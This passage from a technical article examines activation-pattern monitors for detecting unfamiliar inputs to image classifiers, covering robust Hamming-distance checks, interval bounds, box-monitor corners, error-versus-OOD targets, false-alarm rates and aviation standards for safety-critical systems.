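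This guarantee, like the ordinary monitor's, assumes that all classes share a single stored set. If each class had its own set, a small change to the input could change the network's predicted class. The monitor would then look up the pattern in a different set, which might not contain it.

A more serious limitation is that the guarantee covers only images within a small Δ of a training image at every pixel. A new photograph from a car's camera will usually differ from every training photograph by more than that in at least one pixel, so the proof doesn't apply to it. Only a test can show whether the robust monitor raises fewer false alarms on new images.

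If Δ is 2 brightness levels out of 255, making the whole image 10 levels brighter exceeds the limit at every pixel. *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark of methods for training networks to withstand small per-pixel changes, found that the resulting networks coped better than ordinarily trained ones with noise and blur, but worse with changes in brightness and contrast. Lighting matters for the robust monitor because Cheng says small changes in it may have contributed to the variation in his race-track data, and he links such variation to false alarms. A larger Δ would cover bigger changes in lighting, but it would also free more bits.

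On the track, the robust construction reduced false alarms from 0.62% of images to 0.125%, and Cheng reports that detection of the unfamiliar scenes stayed roughly the same.

If both monitors use the same neurons and cut-offs, the robust one accepts everything that the ordinary one accepts, so it can't raise more alarms, whether false or correct. The more important result is therefore the unchanged detection rate, for which Cheng gives no figures. He also doesn't report Δ, the number of test images, or whether the monitors stored on/off patterns or ranges, since his method works with both. The percentages would fit a drop from five false alarms to one in 800 images, or the same proportions in a larger test. He calls the evaluation preliminary, and it is weak evidence for on/off patterns in particular.

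### The price of freed bits

Each freed bit doubles the number of accepted patterns, so *k* freed bits admit 2ᵏ patterns around a single training image. Ten freed bits admit 1,024 patterns, and twenty admit about a million. For comparison, a Hamming radius of 2 on 40 neurons admits 821.

Freeing ten bits thus admits about as many patterns as a radius of 2, but not the same ones. With freed bits, a new pattern can differ in all ten of those positions but in none of the other 30, while a radius of 2 allows differences in any two of the 40. The robust monitor is the better choice if only a few neurons are close to their cut-offs, because it still requires the other neurons to match.

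The monitor accepts some patterns that no permitted change to the input can produce. Suppose one neuron computes *x* and another computes 0.01 − *x*, where *x* is 0.005 on a training image and can change by up to 0.02. Either neuron can switch off, so the software lets each bit be 0 or 1. The monitor therefore accepts the pattern 00, but the neurons can't both be off at once because *x* would have to be at most 0 and at least 0.01.

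#### Loose bounds free too many bits

In a deep network, computing the exact range of every neuron is slow. Cheng's implementation uses interval bound propagation, which calculates the ranges one layer at a time from the ranges in the previous layer. This is fast, and the ranges include every possible value, but the method doesn't account for neurons changing together.

Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, give a small example of interval propagation overestimating a range. An input *z* lies between 0 and 1, and two neurons compute *z* + 2 and −*z* + 2, so their sum is always 4. Interval propagation adds the neurons' separate ranges, 2 to 3 and 1 to 2, and gets 3 to 5. If a neuron in the next layer subtracts 3.5 from the sum, its true value is always 0.5, but its computed range is −0.5 to 1.5. Because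 that range includes zero, a robust monitor would accept either value for the neuron's bit, although no change to *z* can flip it.

For layers without ReLU, Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, express the difference in a formula. If each input can change by ε, the true range of each output extends from its centre by

|W_L ⋯ W₂W₁| ε

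while interval propagation gives

|W_L| ⋯ |W₂| |W₁| ε

|W| is W with every weight replaced by its absolute value, and ε is a list with the same number in each position. In the true range, positive and negative contributions can cancel before the absolute value is taken, but interval propagation removes the signs first, which prevents this. In the example, the true half-width is |1 − 1| × 0.5 = 0, but interval propagation gives (1 + 1) × 0.5 = 1.

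Mao and colleagues prove that, before training, the ratio of the true range to the computed range shrinks polynomially as layers get wider and exponentially as a linear network gets deeper. This is a problem for activation monitors because they usually read a layer near the output.

Xiao and colleagues counted the neurons in a small MNIST network that might switch on or off when each pixel changes by up to 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1. The network had been trained to withstand such changes. The table gives the average count per image for three ways of computing the neurons' ranges. Linear programming is the slowest and most precise. The improved intervals cancel opposing terms where neurons are certain to stay on.

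| Layer | Linear programming | Improved intervals | Plain intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.1 | 61.1 | 61.1 |
| 2 | 185.3 | 186.0 | 188.4 |
| 3 | 31.7 | 43.4 | 70.0 |

The three methods nearly agree in the first two layers, but in the third, which had 100 neurons before the researchers pruned some, plain intervals more than double the count. A robust monitor of that layer would leave about 32 bits free with linear programming and accept about 4.3 billion patterns per image. With plain intervals, it would leave about 70 bits free and accept about 1.2 × 10²¹ patterns. With so many free bits, a monitor would rarely raise an alarm, though Xiao and colleagues did not build one, and a change of 0.1 is large.

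#### Better bounds or a different network

More precise bounds would help. Cheng mentions zonotopes and star sets as alternatives to intervals, since both track how neurons' values depend on one another. *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (2024) reports that affine arithmetic, which also tracks these dependencies, came close to the best possible bounds in reasonable time. Another precise method in that paper was too slow even for a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10.

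Engineers can also train the network so that fewer neurons are likely to flip. When Xiao and colleagues added a penalty for unstable neurons, the plain-interval count of these neurons in the third layer fell from 70.0 to 33.5, while test accuracy dropped only from 98.94% to 98.68%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell more, from 64.6% to 61.1%, for changes of up to 2 brightness levels.

Training directly on interval bounds further reduces the number of neurons that small changes can flip. In *CTBENCH*, changes of up to 2 levels could flip between 0.97% and 1.26% of the neurons in a CIFAR-10 network trained this way. If 1.26% of the neurons in a 512-neuron layer could flip, a robust monitor would free about six bits and admit only 64 patterns per image. But networks trained by this method classified only about 67% of the images correctly, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network that Guérin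 and colleagues tested. The method also requires retraining, so the check can no longer be added to a finished network without changing it.

### Several bits per neuron

Recording roughly how strongly each neuron responds can also make a monitor more precise. Cheng uses three cut-offs to divide a neuron's values into four intervals, labelled 00, 01, 10 and 11 from lowest to highest. If the upper two cut-offs are the lowest and highest values seen in training, the code shows whether a new value is inside the training range, as a box monitor does. For example, if the training values lie between 0.1 and 2, an activation of 50 gets a different code from them.

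The robust version stores every code that a permitted change could produce. With cut-offs at 0, 1 and 2, a neuron whose value can range from 0.9 to 1.05 gets both codes, 01 and 10. The BDD needs two variables per neuron instead of one, so it can handle only half as many neurons.

Cheng's monitor accepts a new input only if its string is in the stored set, so the choice of labels makes no difference. The choice does matter if an engineer adds a Hamming radius, so that the monitor also accepts strings within a few bit flips of a stored one. A rise in a neuron's value from 0.99 to 1.01 changes its code from 01 to 10, which flips both bits, while a much larger rise from −5 to 1.5 changes it from 00 to 10, which flips only one. Cheng and colleagues note in their 2023 tutorial that Hamming distance loses its physical interpretation once a neuron has several bits.

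That is true of this code but not of every code. The table compares this code with a three-bit thermometer code, which adds another 1 for each higher interval.

| Intervals compared | Two-bit codes | Distance | Three-bit codes | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest and second | 00, 01 | 1 | 000, 001 | 1 |
| Second and third | 01, 10 | 2 | 001, 011 | 1 |
| Third and highest | 10, 11 | 1 | 011, 111 | 1 |
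| Lowest and third | 00, 10 | 1 | 000, 011 | 2 |
| Lowest and highest | 00, 11 | 2 | 000, 111 | 3 |

With three bits, the distance equals the number of interval boundaries crossed, so a radius has a clear meaning again. But this encoding needs an extra bit per neuron.

### Searching for accepted inputs far from the data

In *Prioritizing Corners in OoD Detectors via Symbolic String Manipulation*, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2022) use codes of this kind to look for inputs that a monitor wrongly accepts. They examine box monitors, which accept any combination of values within each neuron's training range. They target the corners of a box, where every neuron is close to its lowest or highest training value.

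A box for *n* neurons has 2ⁿ corners, or about 1.1 trillion for 40 neurons. MNIST's 60,000 training images can occupy at most one in 18 million of those corners. The monitor also accepts inputs in all the other corners, which contain no training examples.

To find the empty corners farthest from the data, the researchers give each neuron a code. In the three-bit version, 000 means close to the lower limit, 111 means close to the upper limit, and 001 and 011 stand for the two halves of the range in between. The search has four steps:

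1. Store the codes of all training images in a BDD.
2. Build a second BDD of all corners, which are the strings that contain only 000 and 111 blocks, and remove the corners that training images occupy.
3. Enlarge the set of training codes by one Hamming step at a time, as the 2018 monitor enlarges its comfort zones.
4. Remove the enlarged set from the empty corners.

In the researchers' two-neuron example, the empty corners are 000111, at distance 2 from its nearest training code, 011111, and 111000, at distance 1 from its nearest, 011000. Enlarging the training set by one step removes 111000 and leaves only 000111 to test. BDDs handle whole sets at once, so the computer doesn't have to go through a trillion corners individually. If a monitor has several boxes, the researchers also discard any corner that lies well inside another box.

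They then tested an MNIST network on 1,000 empty corners that were more than three bits from every training code. They picked ten points in each corner and fed them directly into the rest of the network. For many of these points, the network chose a digit with high confidence. In these cases, the monitor would accept the input and the softmax score would give no warning.

As a remedy, the researchers retrained only the part of the network after the monitored layer, so the boxes remained valid. They trained it to assign each digit a probability of about 10% at points in the empty corners. This worked for the corners they tested, but those corners had been used in the retraining, so the result doesn't show how the network behaves in the rest of the trillion corners. Accuracy on ordinary test digits hardly changed (98.80% before and 98.84% after).

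It is also unclear how often real images produce such combinations of neuron values. The researchers chose the values themselves, and some combinations may be impossible for any image to produce. Cheng and colleagues write that only formal verification could settle whether a given combination is possible. However, deliberately manipulated images can defeat detectors that read activations, so engineers shouldn't rely on these monitors to stop an attacker.

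#### Would on/off patterns reject the corners?

An on/off monitor would reject some of these corners and accept others. Suppose two neurons have the values (0, 0), (10, 2) and (2, 10) on three training images. One box around them runs from 0 to 10 for each neuron, leaving the corners (0, 10), (10, 0) and (10, 10) empty. The stored on/off patterns are 00 and 11. With a radius of 0, the monitor rejects the first two corners, whose patterns are 01 and 10, but accepts (10, 10), whose pattern is 11. As with scaled-up inputs, the on/off bits don't show that the values are unusually high. In the three-bit code, that corner is two bits from the nearest training image.

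The same kind of search could check whether a robust monitor accepts patterns far from those of the training images. A pattern that fits ten dashes may differ by up to ten bits from the pattern of the training image that produced them. An engineer could take all patterns within three bits of an original training pattern and remove them from the set that the robust monitor accepts. Any remaining pattern would differ from every training pattern in at least four positions, and the monitor would accept it only because of the dashes. If many remained, the engineer could reduce Δ or compute tighter bounds before using the monitor.

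## What is an alarm worth in a safety-critical system?

An alarm is useful if the response to it prevents more harm than it causes. Hard braking can save a pedestrian whom the network mistook for a shadow, but on a clear motorway it can cause a rear-end collision. An alarm's worth therefore depends on how often it is justified and on what the system does next. Researchers disagree about whether an alarm is justified by an unfamiliar input or by a wrong answer.

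### Errors as the target

Guérin and colleagues argue that a monitor should reject the inputs on which the network is wrong, whether or not they resemble the training data. They define a network's scope as the set of inputs that it gets right. If *f*(*x*) is the network's answer for input *x* and Ω(*x*) is the correct answer, the scope is

D_f = {*x* : *f*(*x*) = Ω(*x*)}

A perfect monitor accepts exactly the inputs in D_f, whereas a perfect OOD detector accepts exactly those from the training distribution, regardless of the network's output.

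Some researchers see out-of-distribution (OOD) detection as a substitute for detecting the network's errors. It assumes that a network is reliable on inputs resembling its training data and unreliable on all others. But anyone with labelled test images can count the errors directly, so there is little reason to judge a monitor by how well it detects OOD inputs. *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Averly, 2023) takes a similar position and sorts inputs by whether the given classifier labels them correctly.

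Guérin and colleagues tested how well detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) images substitutes for detecting a network's errors by simulating a detector that recognises OOD images perfectly. They combined each of three image datasets with nine sets of OOD images: three with new classes, three with altered images and three with images manipulated to fool the network (adversarial attacks). With two networks, this made 54 tests. In the 18 tests with new classes, the perfect detector's median error recall was below 93%, so in at least half of them it missed more than 7% of the network's errors. It missed more errors on altered and attacked images, and many of its alarms there were for images the network had classified correctly.

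The CIFAR-10 network from the brightness example helps explain these results. It misclassifies 630 of 10,000 ordinary test images. The table shows what happens if we add 10,000 OOD images and a perfect OOD detector raises an alarm on exactly those.

| OOD images added | Errors on OOD images | Alarm precision | Error recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| New classes | 10,000 | 100% | 94% |
| Highest brightness | 6,210 | 62% | 91% |
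| Milder brightness | 1,960 | 20% | 76% |

The detector misses the same 630 errors each time. They are a small share only because half of the images are OOD. If one image in 10,000 were OOD, a perfect OOD detector would catch at most one error for every 630 it missed. Even a network that misclassified only 0.1% of ordinary images would, at that rate, make about ten errors on them for each OOD image. The case for targeting errors therefore gets stronger as OOD inputs become rarer in operation.

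### OOD results can rank monitors wrongly

Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors, including the box monitor and the Mahalanobis detector. The box monitor had the highest recall for errors but not for OOD images. The other five monitors need a threshold, and each was given the one that best balanced precision and recall. An engineer wouldn't know that threshold in advance, which weakens the comparison.

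*ImageNet-OOD* (2024) offers an explanation for such reversals. It found that modern detectors improved on earlier benchmarks only by not flagging misclassified in-distribution images, without getting better at detecting OOD ones.

Suppose a network misclassifies 10% of familiar images. Detector A gives these images higher scores than any OOD image, and gives OOD images higher scores than the familiar images the network classifies correctly. Its AUROC for OOD detection is 90%, because 10% of familiar images score higher than the OOD images. Detector B gives all familiar images lower scores than any OOD image, so its AUROC is 100%. If the OOD images belong to classes the network wasn't trained on, the network must misclassify them all. Detector A can then catch every error without a false alarm, while B can do so only for the errors on OOD images.

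The six monitors did not include the 2018 monitor or NAP. The lesson applies mainly to NAP, because its developers judged it by its performance on OOD images, while the 2018 results already concern errors.

Guérin and colleagues also tested leaving out training images that the network misclassifies, which the 2018 monitor does and NAP does not. For a simple box monitor, this raised average error recall from 75% to 77% and left average precision at 68%. The gain was consistent across the 54 tests but too small to justify choosing one design over another.

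### Why flag an unfamiliar input that the network gets right?

A correct answer on an unfamiliar input gives little assurance that the next one will be correct. If engineers tested a network only on dry roads, they know its error rate only for dry roads. When it starts to snow, the network may still recognise every car, but nobody has measured how often it fails in snow. An alarm would signal to the system that the test results no longer apply, which is useful even before the first error occurs.

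Guérin and colleagues' definition also doesn't specify how to build a monitor. Since Ω(*x*) is unknown in operation, the monitor has to rely on some other sign of trouble, such as an unfamiliar input.

Counting errors also requires labelled images, and engineers have none for threats they haven't thought of. A monitor may catch most errors in a test because most of the test images are blurred or badly lit. Its error recall would then be weak evidence that it can catch errors caused by an object the engineers didn't anticipate, such as a scooter.

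These arguments justify recording an unfamiliar input or driving more cautiously. A response as disruptive as an emergency stop needs evidence that the network is probably wrong, because stopping every time the light changes would make a network unusable even if it works well in the new light.

### SENA: learning from right and wrong answers

Ferreira, Guerin and colleagues (2023), in *SENA*, built a monitor that uses the network's training errors as well as its correct answers. It resembles the nearest-pattern detectors but compares real-valued activations by Euclidean distance. For each class, they proceed as follows:

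1. Run all training images of that class through the network, and separate the activations of correctly classified images from those of misclassified ones.
2. Keep the most typical correct activations, a number equal to 10% of the training set.
3. Measure the distances among these typical activations, and from them to the activations of misclassified images.
4. Take the range where the two groups of distances overlap, and set the alarm threshold at the mean plus one standard deviation of the distances in that range.

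In operation, the monitor computes the average distance from the new activations to the typical ones for the predicted class and raises an alarm if that average exceeds the threshold. Nobody has to supply out-of-distribution images or choose a radius.

This procedure sets the threshold for "cat" using images of cats that the network classified as something else. In operation, the threshold has to catch a different kind of error, in which the network answers "cat" for an image of something other than a cat, such as a dog.

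Ferreira and colleagues judged the monitors by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) between alarms and errors. With *a* alarms on errors, *b* alarms on correct answers, *c* errors without an alarm and *d* correct answers without one, it is

MCC = (*ad* − *bc*) / √((*a* + *b*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)(*c* + *d*))

A perfect monitor scores 1 and random alarms score about 0. The monitor in the introductory example scores 0.29, with 10 alarms on errors, 40 false alarms, 10 missed errors and 940 correct answers accepted. The next table averages the published results of 38 experiments.

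| Unfamiliar images | Experiments | Boxes | SENA | Softmax threshold | MaxLogit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New classes | 16 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Altered images | 16 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Adversarial attacks | 6 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.29 |

Both monitors that use activations did better than the three that use only the network's output. Part of that lead may come from Ferreira and colleagues setting the output-based monitors' thresholds on training images, where a well-trained network makes few errors to calibrate them on.

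SENA did no better than the box monitor on new classes and did worse on altered images, even though the box monitor does not use the network's wrong answers. The experiments therefore provide little evidence that using training errors helps. Both monitors also raised many false alarms on altered images that the network classified correctly, so even a monitor designed to detect errors can end up detecting unfamiliar inputs instead.

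Ferreira and colleagues found that the activations of some misclassified images were closer to those of correctly classified images than the correctly classified ones were to each other. No radius can separate such errors from correct answers, and converting the activations to bits wouldn't create a difference that the real values lack.

### False alarms at ten frames per second

A camera that takes ten frames per second produces 36,000 an hour. An alarm rate of 0.6%, which the 2018 digit monitor had at the radius chosen for it, would mean 216 alarms an hour.

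Whether those alarms deserve attention depends on how common the problem is. Suppose one frame in 10,000 is OOD, and the monitor raises an alarm on 95% of OOD frames and 5% of ordinary ones. Among 10,000 frames there will be 0.95 true alarms and about 500 false ones on average, so about 0.2% of alarms are true. In general, if π is the share of OOD frames, *r* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of true alarms is

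π*r* / (π*r* + (1 − π)*f*)

| False-alarm rate | False alarms per hour | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,800 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 360 | 0.9% |
| 0.125% | 45 | 7% |
| 0.0095% | 3.4 | 50% |

The third row uses the rate Cheng's robust monitor reached on the race track. The table makes the stricter settings look better than they are, because it assumes the monitor still detects 95% of OOD frames. In practice, a larger radius prevents false alarms but also makes the monitor miss more OOD frames.

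The same formula applies to errors. If the network is wrong on 1% of frames and the monitor catches 95% of these errors with 5% false alarms, 16% of its alarms are true. An alarm is more likely to be true here only because errors are more common than OOD frames.

### Consecutive frames are not independent

A system could require several alarms in a row before it reacts. If false alarms occurred independently on 5% of frames, the probability of false alarms on three given consecutive frames would be 0.05³, or 0.0125%. At 10 frames per second, that would produce about 4.5 such triples an hour.

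But frames a tenth of a second apart show nearly the same scene. Mud on the lens or a long shadow can produce an unfamiliar pattern in every frame until it disappears. Suppose a false alarm is followed by another with a probability of 90%. The probability of three in a row is then 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 4%, so requiring three in a row lowers the false-alarm rate by less than a fifth. The 1,800 false alarms an hour would come in about 180 episodes averaging one second each, and about 146 of these would last at least three frames.

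Misses are correlated too. If a scooter stays in view for three seconds, the monitor gets 30 frames to detect it. If it had an independent 5% chance of missing the scooter in each frame, it would practically never miss all 30. But a detection rate of 95% per frame may also mean that the monitor detects 95% of scooters in every frame and the other 5% in none, because their activation patterns match those of cars. More frames don't help detect those scooters.

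Combining frames reduces false alarms from causes that change quickly, such as sensor noise, but it delays the alarm. Waiting for two more frames takes 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 5.6 metres. Cheng and colleagues stress in their tutorial that a late alarm may leave too little distance for even full braking to prevent a collision.

Counting alarms over a longer period is better for detecting a lasting change. A monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate raises an average of 150 false alarms in five minutes, or 3,000 frames. The standard deviation would be about 12 if the frames were independent, and is about 51 with the 90% persistence assumed above. In either case, 600 alarms would be a clear sign that something had changed, such as the weather or the camera. This method works even if individual alarms are unreliable, but it is too slow to catch an object that appears suddenly.

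### How many alarms a system tolerates affects which detector is best

In *Out-Of-Distribution Is Not Magic* (2025), Meiri, Dubin and colleagues compared detectors on internet traffic instead of images, at several alarm rates, which they call rejection rates. One network separated benign from malicious traffic, and another assigned traffic to eight known classes. Each took as input the sizes and directions of 100 data packets.

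Adding traffic from other datasets reduced the first network's accuracy from 98% to 73% and the second's from 94% to 74%. Meiri and colleagues then added ODIN or GradBP, which treats an input as unfamiliar if training on it would change the network a lot. The table shows the share of unknown traffic that each detector caught and the network's accuracy on the traffic it accepted.

| Task | Alarm rate | Caught: ODIN | Caught: GradBP | Accuracy: ODIN | Accuracy: GradBP |
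|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign or malicious | 10% | 31% | 30% | 79% | 79% |
| | 30% | 66% | 82% | 87% | 93% |
| | 50% | 75% | 98% | 87% | 99% |
| Eight classes | 10% | 21% | 20% | 79% | 78% |
| | 30% | 70% | 59% | 90% | 87% |
| | 50% | 92% | 84% | 96% | 93% |

The detectors perform almost the same at an alarm rate of 10%. At higher rates, GradBP is better for the first task and ODIN for the second. The published rates imply that about a quarter of the traffic in the first task was unknown, so even a perfect detector that raised alarms on 10% of inputs could have caught only about 40% of the unknown traffic.

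An email filter might hold back 30% of its traffic for closer inspection, but a car can't brake on 30% of frames. When engineers compare a Hamming-distance check with its rivals, they should therefore use the alarm rate their system can tolerate. AUROC also includes performance at rates the system will never use.

### What testing can establish

Suppose a monitor misses a share *p* of a certain kind of OOD input. The probability that it misses none of *n* independent examples is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Engineers who see no misses can rule out, with 95% confidence, any *p* for which this probability is below 5%. The highest remaining value is

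*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

After 300 examples without a miss, the miss rate is at most about 1%. With one miss in 300, the limit rises to about 1.6%. To support a claim of 95% detection, engineers need at least 59 examples without a miss.

The examples must be independent, so 300 frames of ten scooters count for little more than ten examples. If the monitor missed none of the ten, its miss rate for scooters could still be as high as 26%. If one frame in 10,000 is OOD and each encounter lasts three seconds, a car meets one unfamiliar object every 8.3 hours on average, so collecting 300 encounters takes 2,500 hours on the road.

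Engineers can stage the encounters instead, but the limit then applies only to the kinds they stage, and not to others such as a mattress on the road. A test with no misses on 100 scooters, 100 cows and 100 fallen loads limits the miss rate to 1% for that mixture and to 3% for each kind.

Retraining the network also calls for new tests. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 56 ResNet-50 networks trained with different methods and found that OOD detection at first improved with accuracy, then declined as advanced training methods raised accuracy further. The best detector also depended on the training method. After retraining, a Hamming-distance check needs a new stored set, and its old detection rate may no longer hold even if the network is more accurate.

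### After an alarm

The less harm a response does when an alarm is false, the more false alarms the system can tolerate. Let *B* be the harm that a response prevents when the alarm is true, *C* the harm it causes when the alarm is false, and *q* the share of alarms that are true. Responding is worthwhile on average if *qB* > (1 − *q*)*C*. If 0.2% of alarms are true, as in the example above, *B* must be more than about 500 times *C*. Comparing the frame with a radar reading could easily meet this condition, but an emergency stop in fast traffic might not.

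#### Other sensors

A second check can filter the alarms before the car reacts. Suppose it confirms 90% of true alarms and 1% of false ones. That leaves 18 of the 1,800 false alarms an hour, and about one in seven of the remaining alarms is true. The two checks together detect 85.5% of OOD frames, compared with 95% for the first check alone.

This calculation assumes that the second check fails independently of the first. A second camera behind the same dirty windscreen wouldn't meet that condition. Radar would be a better choice, though it may confirm that an object is there without identifying it.

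#### Slowing down or stopping

A car can respond to alarms in stages. It might increase its following distance after one alarm, slow down if the alarms continue, and stop only if another sensor confirms a problem. Each stage needs its own limit on false alarms. Stopping is unsafe in some places, such as a tunnel or a railway crossing, and an aircraft can't stop in flight.

#### Asking a person

A doctor can look at a flagged image for several minutes, but a driver may have only a second or two to react. The number of alarms also matters. Wang and colleagues' monitor sent more than a third of all digits to a person to check, which is a lot for a network that is almost 99% accurate. A driver who got 216 alarms an hour, most of them false, would soon ignore them.

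#### Collecting training data

Saving a flagged frame for later is the least demanding response to an alarm. People can label it without time pressure, which shows whether the network was wrong and gives engineers a new training example. An unfamiliar frame is useful for training even if the network's answer was correct, so false alarms by Guérin and colleagues' definition are not necessarily wasted.

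If engineers label only the frames the monitor flags, they learn how many alarms coincide with network errors, but not how many errors the monitor misses. To estimate the misses, they also have to label a random sample of the frames it accepted. If the network errs on one accepted frame in 1,000, a sample of 10,000 will contain about ten missed errors.

### Standards and regulators

In road vehicles, ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by faults, such as a broken chip. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken but a function can't handle the situation, such as when a network mistakes a scooter for a car. ISO/PAS 8800 addresses the safety of AI in road vehicles more generally.

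Aviation guidance is closer to the purpose of a Hamming-distance check. Torens and Gupta (2025), of the German Aerospace Center, summarise it in a poster on AI for aircraft landings. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) recommends that developers define an AI system's operating conditions and use them to train and certify it. According to the poster, certification guidance requires supervision of the environmental conditions during operation and calls for a check that they match the training distribution.

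Safety-critical use favours flagging unfamiliar inputs, even when the network is right. Simple instruments can check many operating conditions. In the poster's example, a clock is enough for a system that may operate only between 10 a.m. and 2 p.m. But Cheng and colleagues point out that developers often fail to write down all the conditions and define some of them only through the data they collected. Comparing inputs with patterns from training could help with the unlisted conditions.

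The evidence a developer needs depends on the monitor's role. In *EASA Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2026), EASA wants the effort to match the safety risk and the degree of reliance on the AI system. So a Hamming-distance check that only selects frames for labelling would need far less evidence than one that decides whether an aircraft continues its landing.

EASA is still developing its rules for AI in aviation. *Artificial Intelligence Concept Paper Issue 2* (EASA, 2024) includes guidance for systems that make decisions automatically under human oversight. In *NPA 2025-07*, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. A second proposal, planned for 2026, was to apply this framework to individual areas of aviation, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence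 for Aviation is now open*.

It is unclear whether any system in regular service uses a Hamming-distance check. The papers on the front-car system, the race track and the retina classifier describe case studies and trials, and manufacturers may not publish how they monitor their networks. There is therefore no public operating record for estimating how often such a check prevents harm or interrupts a correct decision.
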